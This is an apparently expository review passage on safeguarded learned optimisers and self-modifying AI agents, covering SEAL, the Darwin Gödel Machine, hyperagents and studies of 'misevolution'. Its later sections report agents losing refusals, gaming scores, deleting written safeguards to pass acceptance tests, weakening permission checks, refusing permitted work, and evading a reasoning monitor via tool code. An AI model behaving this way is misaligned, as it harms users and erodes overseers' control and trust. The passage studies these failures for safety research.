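*Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces Safe-L2O, a guard that uses a hand-written optimiser as a fallback for a learned one. The fallback is a rule T, such as one step of gradient descent, that is known to lead to a solution when applied repeatedly. T leaves a solution unchanged, so the distance between a point x and T(x), called the *residual*, measures progress towards a solution. The system can calculate the residual without knowing the solution.

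At each step, Safe-L2O does the following:

1. The learned optimiser proposes a new point, y.
2. The guard calculates the residual of y, ‖y − T(y)‖.
3. If the residual is at most aμ, the system moves to y. Here a is a fixed number below 1, and μ is a reference value based on earlier residuals.
4. Otherwise, the system ignores y and takes the fallback step T(x) from its current point x.
5. If the residual at the new point is small enough, the guard updates μ.

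With the loss ½(w − 10)² again and gradient descent at step size 0.5 as the fallback, the residual is half the distance from w to 10. If w starts at 0, μ starts at 5. With a = 0.9, the guard accepts any proposal whose residual is at most 4.5. The learned optimiser proposes 8, which has a residual of 1, so the guard accepts it. If μ is now the latest accepted residual, 1, the limit falls to 0.9. If the next proposal is 13, its residual is 1.5, so the guard rejects it and takes the fallback step from 8 to 9.

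The guard can be more lenient. If the new μ is a quarter of the latest residual plus three quarters of the old μ, it equals 4 and the limit is 3.6. The guard then accepts 13, although 13 is further from the solution than 8. Heaton and colleagues allow this because some good learned optimisers produce worse estimates for a few steps before reaching a better result.

They prove that the distance to the set of solutions shrinks to zero under these assumptions:

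- The problem has a solution, and the points that T leaves unchanged are exactly the solutions.
- T is an *averaged* operator, a mathematical condition that makes its repeated use converge. Gradient descent satisfies it when the loss is convex and smooth and the step size is small enough.
- The residual grows without limit as x moves infinitely far away.
- If the guard accepts learned steps infinitely often, μ shrinks to zero. All the formulas that they offer for μ have this property.

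If the guard accepts only finitely many learned steps, the system eventually uses only the fallback, which converges. If it accepts infinitely many, μ shrinks to zero and forces the residuals down with it, and the fallback steps in between cannot increase them. The system therefore converges however bad the learned optimiser is.

In four numerical experiments, Heaton and colleagues also applied learned optimisers to data unlike their training data.

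| Problem | Change from the training data | Use of the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering sparse signals | More non-zero entries, with larger values | Only at steps 2, 7 and 12 |
| Recovering sparse signals with sparse noise | The same, for both signal and noise | About 50% of cases at step 3, none at step 7 |
| Removing noise from an image | Black and white specks instead of Gaussian noise | Intermittently after step 2 |
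| Least squares with non-negative answers | Larger values | Never |

In the first three experiments, the unguarded optimiser diverged on the unfamiliar data and the guarded one converged. In the fourth, the learned optimiser handled the change without the guard. A few well-timed fallback steps can evidently be enough for convergence, but these problems are all convex, and most neural networks have non-convex losses.

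### A guard that compares losses

Vítků and colleagues designed a simpler guard for neural networks. In its basic form, the guard computes one step with a learned optimiser and another with gradient descent, both from the same point, and takes whichever gives the lower loss.

They prove that the weights converge to the best possible values if the loss is smooth and *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. The fallback must use a small enough constant step size. If it works from random batches of data, the step size must instead shrink, and the gradient must be correct on average and have limited variance.

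Let G be the loss's greatest curvature and c its least. With a step size of 1/G, each step of gradient descent on the full data multiplies the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss by at most 1 − c/G. The guard takes a learned step only if it gives a lower loss than the gradient descent step, so the same limit applies whichever step it takes.

Comparing losses over the full data would be slow, so in practice each optimiser takes ten steps on the same ten batches, and the guard compares the results on ten new batches. On the handwritten digits, the guarded system kept most of the learned optimiser's early speed and switched to gradient descent when the loss began to rise. On a convolutional network trained with colour photographs, it used the fallback from the beginning, while the learned optimiser and Safe-L2O both diverged. Safe-L2O's theorem does not cover such networks,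 and Vítků and colleagues, who ran the comparison, say that other settings might have helped Safe-L2O.

Their own guard sometimes chose wrongly. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the loss began to rise again after about 20,000 steps. By then it was so low that random variation between batches could exceed the difference between the two proposals. For example, if one proposal is better by 0.001 but the measured difference has a standard error of 0.01, the guard will choose the worse one about 46% of the time. The guard accepts proposals greedily throughout training, so this error can recur. Using more batches per comparison fixed the problem but made the checks less frequent.

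In many of the tests, Adam alone eventually did better than the guarded system because the system's fallback was plain gradient descent. Using Adam as the fallback improved the results, but the theorem then applies only if Adam is guaranteed to converge on that problem.

### What convergence leaves open

Both guards' theorems cover behaviour after unlimited steps, but a robot may have time for only 20 steps before it must move. In *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, Sambharya and Stellato (2024) offer guarantees for a fixed number of steps. They run a hand-written optimiser on a sample of problems and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate for new problems from the same source. For example, if it met its target on all 1,000 problems in a random sample, an operator could be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 0.3% of new ones.

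The guarantee for a learned optimiser needs a stricter calculation if the problems used to calculate it also helped to train the optimiser. Sambharya and Stellato use PAC-Bayes theory, which adds a penalty for how far training has moved the optimiser's weights from a range chosen in advance. They also train the optimiser to minimise the resulting limit. The guarantee can cover any outcome that the operator can measure, including missed faults, but it no longer holds if new problems come from a different source, which is when a guard is most useful.

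The steps before convergence may also matter. Vítků and colleagues found that their learned optimiser typically begins by raising the loss a lot, apparently to explore the surrounding loss landscape, and that it does not work without this phase. This is harmless if people use only the finished model, but the sensor monitor sounds alarms while it learns, so a temporary threshold of 13 °C could cause it to miss real faults even if the threshold later settled at the right value.

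A model can fully meet its training objective and still perform badly on new data. Bai and colleagues trained an image classifier on 45,000 pictures, 4,500 of which had wrong labels. With AdamW, the final model reproduced all 4,500 wrong labels, and its accuracy on new pictures was only 73.5%. OPAL reached 78.6% and reproduced only 4% of the wrong labels. Its agent had access to the loss on a separate set of correctly labelled pictures. AdamW with averaged weights, chosen using that same set, reached 77.5%, so much of the improvement came from having reliable labels to check against. The sensor monitor would need a similar check, such as a second technician's inspections, to avoid learning the first technician's mistakes.

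## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure

OPAL's agent rewrites another model's optimiser but doesn't change its own procedure, which people designed. Other researchers have built agents that also change how they improve themselves, and have tested them on benchmarks and in simulators, not in deployed systems. When such an agent's score rises, it may have become better at the task, better at improving itself, or both. Separating these effects requires an experiment that holds one of them fixed.

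### SEAL writes its own training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a language model that writes instructions for its own further training. Each set of instructions, called a *self-edit*, contains training text, settings such as the step size, or both.

In the inner loop, SEAL reads new material and writes a self-edit, which a standard training procedure applies to a copy of the model. The outer loop tests the updated copy and, if it does well, trains the original model to write more self-edits like that one. As with rewritten code, there is no meta-gradient, so the outer loop has to test each edit.

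Training SEAL is slow. In the main experiment, SEAL wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the researchers tested each edit three times and kept the best one per passage. Each of the two rounds therefore took 750 inner loops, or about six hours on two H100 chips. The researchers had first tried two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, but training with them was unstable.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B (about 7 billion weights), had to learn facts from short passages and then answer questions without seeing the text. Its self-edits were lists of statements that follow from the passage.

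| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage plus statements by the same model before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage plus statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The outer loop added 7.3 points in the first setting and 2.8 in the second. For single passages, SEAL leads GPT-4.1, a much larger model, by only 0.7 points, a difference that may be due to chance with 974 questions.

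In that experiment, people tuned the step size and other settings. In a second, a model with about 1 billion weights chose its own settings for a set of visual puzzles, including the step size, the number of passes through the data, and how to make extra examples by rotating or resizing the puzzles. On eight new puzzles, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the outer loop. But the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could all solve with a configuration people already knew, so SEAL was learning to approach a known configuration.

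Most of these tests discarded the updated copy after each self-edit. When Zweiger and colleagues kept each update and applied the next on top of it, performance on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. SEAL's reward included no incentive to retain earlier knowledge. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every training passage, which most workplaces don't have.

SEAL belongs to the third case in the opening section, where a fixed outer loop adapts the learning strategy. A self-edit could in principle be any program, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL's self-edits can only supply data and settings to a fixed update procedure. SEAL also uses the same weights to write the self-edits and answer the questions, so the outer loop could affect both. Zweiger and colleagues mention an alternative in which a teacher model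 writes the edits and a separate student model learns from them, which would show more directly whether the edits had improved.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes code instead of weights. It takes its name from Schmidhuber's proof-seeking Gödel machine but relies on tests, not proofs. It starts with one coding agent, made of a frozen language model and the program around it. As Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe it, each round has four steps:

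1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and the record of its attempt at a task, and writes a plan for one improvement.
3. The parent carries out the plan by editing a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent, the child, on coding tasks. If the child runs, it joins the archive with its score.

A child agent stays in the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, and it may become a parent itself. This is useful if a change improves the score only after a later change. In the follow-up experiments, many of the best agents had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

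The follow-up uses a parent-selection rule similar to the original. Agent i, with score s_i and n_i working children, gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s_i-\bar s)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where s̄ is the average of the three best scores in the archive. The chance of selection is proportional to this weight. Suppose the archive holds three agents that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and have four, zero and one children. The system picks the best agent 19% of the time, the middle one 64% and the worst one 17%. The best agent has already had four chances to produce something better, so the rule favours the one that has had none.

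People wrote the step 2 prompt for "ONE detailed plan that would improve the agent's coding ability", and the agent cannot change it. The fixed prompt limits the agent less on coding tasks, because getting better at them also makes it better at editing itself. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the original machine's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 training tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

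For other tasks, this link breaks. An agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own program.

### One program that can edit all of itself

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, whose paper was last revised in November 2026, extended the machine to such tasks. A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts. The *task agent* does the task, and the *meta agent* edits the program, including its own code. For the sensor monitor, the task agent would flag faulty sensors, and the meta agent would rewrite the flagging code.

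The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the response. Its meta agent can run commands and edit files, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. It also has access to earlier test results and the number of rounds left. There is no hand-written planning step.

The meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls to the language model. In the main experiments it cannot change the language model itself, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or the parent-selection rule. Hyperagents come close to the fourth case, where a system can change the outer loop too, but people still set the rules for choosing parent agents and scoring them. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the scores and to keep the runs comparable. They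 also ran agent-written code in isolated containers to guard against harmful changes.

The researchers trained each hyperagent on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward in the training task and get its body as high as possible in the test task. The table gives the median test score from five runs of 100 rounds each, with 95% confidence intervals.

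| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent fixed at its initial version | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive, each child replaces its parent | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by people | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

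The third row is the most important comparison. In those runs, the initial meta agent made every edit, though the task agent could still change and the archive still grew. Hyperagents did significantly better on both tasks, which suggests that changes to the meta agent helped.

The customised machine, whose planning prompt people rewrote to suit tasks other than coding, is a harder comparison. Hyperagents had no significant advantage over it, but they didn't need this manual rewriting. On robot reward design, the customised machine's median score equals that of a simple hand-written reward for height, under which the robot just stands as tall as it can. Hyperagents nearly always found rewards that taught the robot to jump.

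Hyperagents improved about as much on coding as the original machine did. Their score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 training tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark.

### What a starting score of zero means

The gap between 0.0 and 0.710 on paper review overstates the difference in judgement. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so the scoring program could not read them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an interface failure. The underlying model could already review papers to some extent.

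Most of the rise to 0.710 could come from producing answers in a readable format. One intermediate agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so giving the same valid answer every time would score about 0.5. That leaves roughly 0.2 for better decisions. The median run with a fixed meta agent never solved the formatting problem in 100 rounds. An engineer could have fixed it with a few lines of code, and the comparison might then have looked quite different.

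Robot reward design is a fairer test because the initial agent sometimes succeeded, although its reward functions often failed to run. The fixed meta agent scored 0.213 and the changing one scored 0.372. These results cover one type of robot and one test task.

Five runs is also a small sample. Zhang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results by size. With five pairs, the exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if one method wins every time. The reported values below 0.05 therefore probably come from a one-sided or approximate version of the test.

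The researchers matched the number of rounds but not the amount of computation, so a revised meta agent could make more calls to the language model in each round than the initial one, up to a time limit. Some of its advantage may come from those extra calls. For paper review, the language model may also have memorized some of the conferences' decisions, which are public.

### Measuring the improver by itself

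To test the meta agent separately, Zhang and colleagues defined *improvement@k*, or imp@k. They freeze a meta agent M and let it create up to k new task agents, beginning with a given task agent A. They then pick the new agent with the best score on a validation set and measure how much better it does than A on separate test tasks:

$$\text{imp@}k = S_{\text{test}}(A^*) - S_{\text{test}}(A)$$

where A* is the agent picked on the validation set. Using separate tasks for the choice is important. Suppose A is right half the time and none of 50 changes makes any difference. If each new agent took a test of 100 questions and their errors were independent, the luckiest would score about 0.61. Choosing it by its test score would give an apparent gain of 0.11 from chance alone.

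The researchers then moved hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks to a new one, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They chose one agent from each of the five earlier runs, according to how well its descendants had done rather than its own score:

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j\in D(i)} (s_j - s_i)\,0.6^{\,d(i,j)}$$

D(i) is the set of agent i's descendants, and d(i, j) is the number of generations between i and j. A child that scores 0.1 more than its parent contributes 0.06 to the sum, while a great-grandchild with the same gain contributes about 0.02. This rule can also favour an agent with a fault that its children easily repair, so it should be judged by whether the chosen agents help on a new task.

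In the transfer experiment, Zhang and colleagues separated the code changes to the task agent from those to the meta agent and transferred either set alone, both, or neither. They ran each combination for 50 rounds with the meta agent frozen.

| What they transferred | Gain in each of five runs | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
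| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit, and the result is consistent across runs. It is the paper's best evidence that a system can learn an improvement procedure on some tasks and apply it successfully to others. By comparison, agents transferred from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of zero.

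However, the starting score was again zero because of formatting. A transferred meta agent that had learned to read error reports and check the output format would show a large gain even if it had learned nothing else about improving a grader. The results do not show how much of the 0.620 came from repairing the format and how much came from improving the grades.

Another experiment started from ProofAutoGrader, a working grader written by people. Using a transferred meta agent, the system raised the grader's test score from 0.670 to 0.700 in 200 rounds. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader recognised more of the partly correct and almost correct solutions, but its recognition rate for fully correct ones fell by 6 percentage points. This gain of a few points over a competent grader is perhaps a better guide to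 what an operator could expect than a gain of 0.6 over one that returned unreadable answers.

### What the meta agents had learned

Zhang and colleagues read the code and found that several meta agents had built themselves tools nobody had asked for. One was a performance tracker, which stored every generation's score and compared the average of the last five with the average of the previous five. Another was a persistent memory, a file of notes that later generations could read.

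The meta agent's notes included diagnoses as well as scores. In one run, it noted that generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, accepting only 38% of the papers that the conferences had accepted. Generation 64 was more balanced and judged 61% correctly. The next change overcorrected, and generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and judged only 52% correctly. After noting this, the meta agent added explicit reasons for rejecting a paper.

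Some meta agents also checked whether an agent was giving one answer too often. This check caught the agent that accepted 99% of papers, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after a correction. Other meta agents planned around the number of rounds remaining, making major redesigns while more than five were left and cautious fixes near the end.

These are sensible engineering habits that could plausibly help with many kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues attribute the successful transfer to them, but they judged this from reading the code. The transfer experiment swapped whole meta agents, so it can't show whether the memory mattered more than the tracker, or whether either was essential. A useful comparison would be to give a fixed meta agent similar tools written by an engineer.

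### Whether the gains compound

If a system gets better at improving itself, each improvement could in theory make the next one easier. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents on the grading task for 200 rounds and let the meta agent keep changing. Hyperagents that started from transferred agents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720), and those that started from the initial agent reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680). The difference was not significant.

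In the earlier experiment, where the meta agent was frozen, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.630 after 50 rounds. A further 150 rounds and the freedom to keep rewriting the meta agent raised the median only to 0.640. The transferred procedure seems to have given a head start, after which both groups approached a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues say that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and the scoring stayed the same. They do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

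The frozen language model may be another reason for the ceiling, because a meta agent can change how the program uses the model but not the knowledge stored in its weights.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also let the hyperagent rewrite the parent-selection rule, which initially chose parents at random. In every run, the hyperagent soon arrived at a version of the upper confidence bound, a well-known method that adds a bonus for options with few trials. The average score over the paper and robot tasks was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-written one. These differences were not significant either, and they give no reason to replace the hand-written rule.

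### Other attempts to isolate the improver

According to Lu, a fair comparison of two improvers should start both with the same task agent, information, permitted changes and scoring. It should also report gains against the number of tests, the amount of text the language model processed and the computing time. A version that keeps searching with a frozen improver then shows how much of the gain comes from extra search. Hyperagents passed a test of this kind when measured in rounds, but not in computation.

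*RSIFlow* (2026) compares successive versions of a meta agent by giving each the same initial task agent. Each score is an average over two benchmarks.

| Meta agent | Coding | Tool use | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial task agent) | 48.25 | 29.70 | 34.52 |
| Version 0 | 48.30 | 30.40 | 44.62 |
| Version 1 | 46.32 | 31.16 | 45.04 |
| Version 2 | 67.90 | 31.51 | 43.99 |

Version 2 was far better than its predecessors at improving a coding agent. All three versions had the same starting point, so inherited task-level gains cannot explain the difference. But version 1 had made coding slightly worse, and version 2 did slightly worse than version 1 on question answering. An operator who approved a new meta agent based on its coding results could not assume that it would help on other tasks.

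A system that can change its improver may also leave it unchanged. When *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) ran a hyperagent on a task called Combat, the agent could edit the entire codebase. Of the 80 changes it kept, 46.2% were to prompts or memory, 53.8% were to the surrounding code that runs the task, and none were to the improver (the meta agent). It still scored 1.433 on new tasks of medium difficulty, compared with 1.326 for the best of three related systems whose changes shifted towards the improver. Those systems started from a different program, so their lower scores may not be due to changing the improver. Still, the hyperagent's result shows that a self-modifying system can improve at a task without changing its learning strategy.

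The results of *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) suggest that an improver's gains depend on the evidence it receives. The researchers wrote a second meta agent from scratch, on different software, and gave it the same failure record, permitted changes and acceptance test as the first. The original raised the score on 86 tasks by 11.92 points, and two runs of the replacement raised it by 10.47 and 9.30. Both meta agents derived the same repair from the same sixteen failures. In one paired comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.85 points in the original's favour to 4.65 in the replacement's, so a moderate difference remains possible.

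This seems to conflict with the transfer experiment, in which the meta agent made nearly all the difference, but the different starting points may explain it. Zhang and colleagues compared a bare meta agent with ones that had built their own tools for collecting and reading evidence. In the other experiment, both meta agents ran on established coding tools, and people had already supplied the evidence and a procedure for locating faults. A better meta agent may matter less once it has good records to work from. If so, a complete log of missed faults and false alarms would be a better first addition to the sensor monitor than a program that rewrites its own improvement code.

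Two other designs try to separate the levels during learning as well as in the final test. When a system scores higher after changing its improvement procedure, the new procedure may have caused the gain, or the system may have started from a better state. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026) addresses this by restoring the earlier state and varying only the procedure, so that the system learns from matched comparisons. To do the same with the monitor, the operator would save its threshold and records, then run the old and new procedures from that saved state.

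*Skill∞* (2026) refines a written guide to improving an agent's skills on tasks from several domains, scoring each version by the average gain it produces. The finished guide is then used to improve the agent's skills on the target tasks. Because the guide is fixed before release, the people who release the system can test the improvement procedure in advance.

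## Experiments that looked for harm from self-modification

Most experiments on self-modifying agents measure how much the agents improve. A smaller group tests for harm by comparing an agent's safety before and after it changes itself, or by comparing the agent with a copy that doesn't change. The experiments below all ran on benchmarks or in simulated environments, not in deployed systems. In most of them, the agents changed their task parameters while people kept the learning strategy fixed.

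*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term *misevolution* for self-modification that leads to unintended harm. It covers changes an agent makes to its language model's weights, its memory, its tools, and its workflow (the sequence of steps that produces an answer).

| Route | Agent and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | SEAgent: unsafe completion of risky computer tasks | 39.5% | 55.3% |
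| Memory | SE-Agent: refusal of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Tools | Average of eight models: unsafe outcome when reusing a self-made tool | – | 65.5% |
| Workflow | AFlow: refusal of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The SEAgent figures come from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026). SE-Agent is a different system, despite its name.

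### How each route led to harm

Absolute-Zero is a language model that trains on coding problems it writes for itself. It tries to solve each problem, a program checks the answer, and the model's weights are adjusted to reward correct answers and problems that are useful for learning. The reward does not include anything to preserve the model's refusal of harmful requests, so training can weaken it as a side effect. Every version that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, although the self-written problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over runs of 200 training steps, with a safety test every ten steps. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising where it recently failed, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

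**Memory.** SE-Agent worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies for solving them. With those strategies in its prompt and its weights unchanged, it refused far fewer of 160 requests for malicious code than an agent with no stored strategies. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of a longer prompt.

Another experiment used AgentNet, a method for storing past cases and retrieving similar ones. For example, a customer-service agent might store each case with the action it took and the customer's rating. When a new customer writes in, the agent retrieves similar cases, finds that refunds earned high ratings, and offers a refund the customer never asked for. The ratings recorded whether customers were pleased, but not whether the shop should have paid. In a medical version, the agent suggested deep breathing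 to a user with a gunshot wound.

Across 40 cases of this kind, seven language models acted against the interests of users or the business 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the experiment measured how agents respond to a misleading history, not how often they would acquire one. In a separate simulation, an agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, and this one event was apparently enough to change its behaviour.

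**Tools.** Each of 25 tests had two tasks. For example, the first might be to write a tool that unpacks an archive of files. The second would then supply an archive whose file paths could lead outside the intended folder, so a tool that didn't check those paths might overwrite a system file. The tool was unsafe in 34.5% of runs. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound, but the agent left out a necessary check when using it. The total of 65.5% doesn't show how much reusing tools increased failures, because an agent that wrote fresh code for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

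Agents were even worse at spotting other people's unsafe code. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects. When asked to turn these samples into tools, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time.

**Workflow.** AFlow spent 20 rounds revising a workflow to solve more programming problems. The best version made three separate attempts at each problem and had a language model choose among them. For harmful requests, the chooser could prefer the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful. Having three attempts may explain much of the change. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time independently, and the chooser always passed over refusals, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did:

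$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That is close to the measured 5.6%, although attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent.

### How much the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these problems. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 points it had lost. A similar instruction cut harmful choices in the AgentNet cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. Telling AFlow's chooser to consider safety recovered 7.5 of the roughly 31 points lost.

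Telling agents to assess outside code before using it produced the largest improvement, raising the share of malicious samples the best model refused from 7.3% to 69.0%. An operator also needs to know how often this instruction makes an agent refuse safe code. For self-made tools, the researchers propose a security scan when the agent creates a tool and another check when it reuses one, but they did not test either.

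### Changing agents compared with unchanging ones

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-modifying personal assistants with copies that could not change. Each of its 48 sequences had five tasks during which one assistant could modify itself, then five safety tests with modification switched off. Depending on the sequence, the assistant could rewrite its standing instructions, its tools, or its procedures for storing and retrieving memories. The memory procedures are part of the learning strategy, so the study covers changes to both task parameters and learning strategies.

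With three language models, the changing assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanging ones failed none. Part of this difference comes from the method, because an automated search revised the tests to find cases where only the changing assistant failed. A fairer comparison counts every draft the search tried. The changing assistants failed 1,105 of those 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanging ones failed 833 (24%). The changing assistants also completed more of the 720 tasks (47.2% against 35.7%).

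Changes to tools caused failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 37.1% for changes to memory procedures. One assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, instead of by default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, which caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe cases. It did worst on changes to tools, because the reasoning could look harmless while the fault was in the tool's code.

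In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single bad experience can cause harm after the task that produced it has ended. They erased everything between tasks except the agent's library of saved skills. Each of 25 sequences mixed nine attacker-written tasks with nine ordinary ones, then ended with three ordinary tasks in a new session. For comparison, agents that saved no skills ran the same tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried the harm into the new session. Because an attacker supplied the harmful experience, the study measures how skills preserve harm, not how often ordinary work produces it.

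### When the score leaves something out

Results like these could have at least three causes, each needing a different remedy. The score may omit something that matters, a change may suit past data but not new data, or small losses may accumulate even though each change passes its test.

AFlow's score counted solved programming problems, so a workflow lost no points for complying with harmful requests. In tests of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent described earlier, one agent raised its score without fixing the fault the score was meant to measure. Both cases suggest that the problem came from something the score left out, but neither experiment tested this by changing what the score covered.

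In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) came much closer to isolating this cause. They ran 411 improvement loops on agents whose instructions included four written safeguards. In 393 of the loops, each round included a proposal to delete one safeguard, and the deletion was kept only if it passed an acceptance test. In one setting, the agent cleared old entries from a simulated computer service, and a safeguard required it to ask the owner before deleting anything. The researchers made some owners fail to reply, which left tasks unfinished and let them adjust how much the safeguard hindered the agent's work.

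The acceptance test was a paired statistical test at the 5% level on 40 tasks. The share of ordinary tasks sacrificed to the protection rose over five levels, from zero to 32%. At those levels, in order, 0, 0, 1, 6 and 4 of the 6 loops lost their protection. Nothing else in the set-up changed, so the conflict between safety and the score explains the pattern.

Testing on more tasks made the problem worse. When the safeguard made the agent fail 15% of ordinary tasks, the agent stayed protected in all six loops if changes were tested on 20 tasks, but in none of the six if they were tested on 40. The larger test was better at detecting the real gain in score from deleting the safeguard. An error budget would not reliably block such a change either, because it limits the acceptance of changes that bring no gain.

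### When a change fits only past data

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions. Each round produced four versions, and the loop kept the best if it beat the current one on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

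The main study used a design fixed in advance and covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each. The examples of past mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so only the size of the test varied. This isolates how choosing changes on too little data affects accuracy, but not how it affects safety. Larger tests brought the reported gains closer to the real gains but did not always increase the real gains. Accuracy on unseen questions improved with test size on a question-sorting task but not on school maths.

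An edit that passes every test can become unsafe when the system's rules later change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that must check a user's permission before each protected action. Language models edited the programs to make them cheaper to run. One edit, which passed every test, made the program store the permission and check again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. After four rounds of editing, the researchers made permission also depend on a grant elsewhere in the system, which someone could withdraw without changing that version number. If that happened, the edited program would continue to act on a permission that no longer existed.

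Of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe under the new rules. The original programs, which checked permission every time, all remained correct. Both versions faced the same change, so the edits caused the failures. But programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those edited by a Qwen model stayed correct.

The refund agent probably had both problems. Its ratings did not account for the shop's interests, and its past cases did not fit the new customer. The AgentNet experiment does not separate the two.

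### When small losses add up

Absolute-Zero's steady decline looks like small losses adding up, but no step had to pass a safety test, so the decline only suggests this cause. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites other work in which small losses add up until an agent's safety collapses.

So and colleagues tested the idea directly with an agent that reads notes containing login details, some of which belong to another user. One safeguard labels each note with its owner, and another tells the agent to check the details against the user's own. With the main model, either safeguard was enough alone, so deleting one causes almost no visible harm, but deleting the other later may leave the agent unprotected. The researchers call the first deletion *masked*.

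When the acceptance test kept any version with a higher score, five of six loops ended without protection. Three of the tests that ignored harm together accepted 32 masked deletions, and the 114 trap tasks in the accompanying batches revealed no new harm. The paired statistical test kept all six loops protected here, because deleting a safeguard hardly affected the score and the test rejected most changes that had no clear benefit.

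Another test, which checked each version for harm in 120 runs, also kept all six loops protected, but in five of them one more deletion could have removed the protection. The researchers then replaced the language model with a weaker one that relied mainly on the owner labels. Because of the lost safeguards, agents from these loops misused another user's login in 21% of runs, compared with 0.4% for agents from the paired test.

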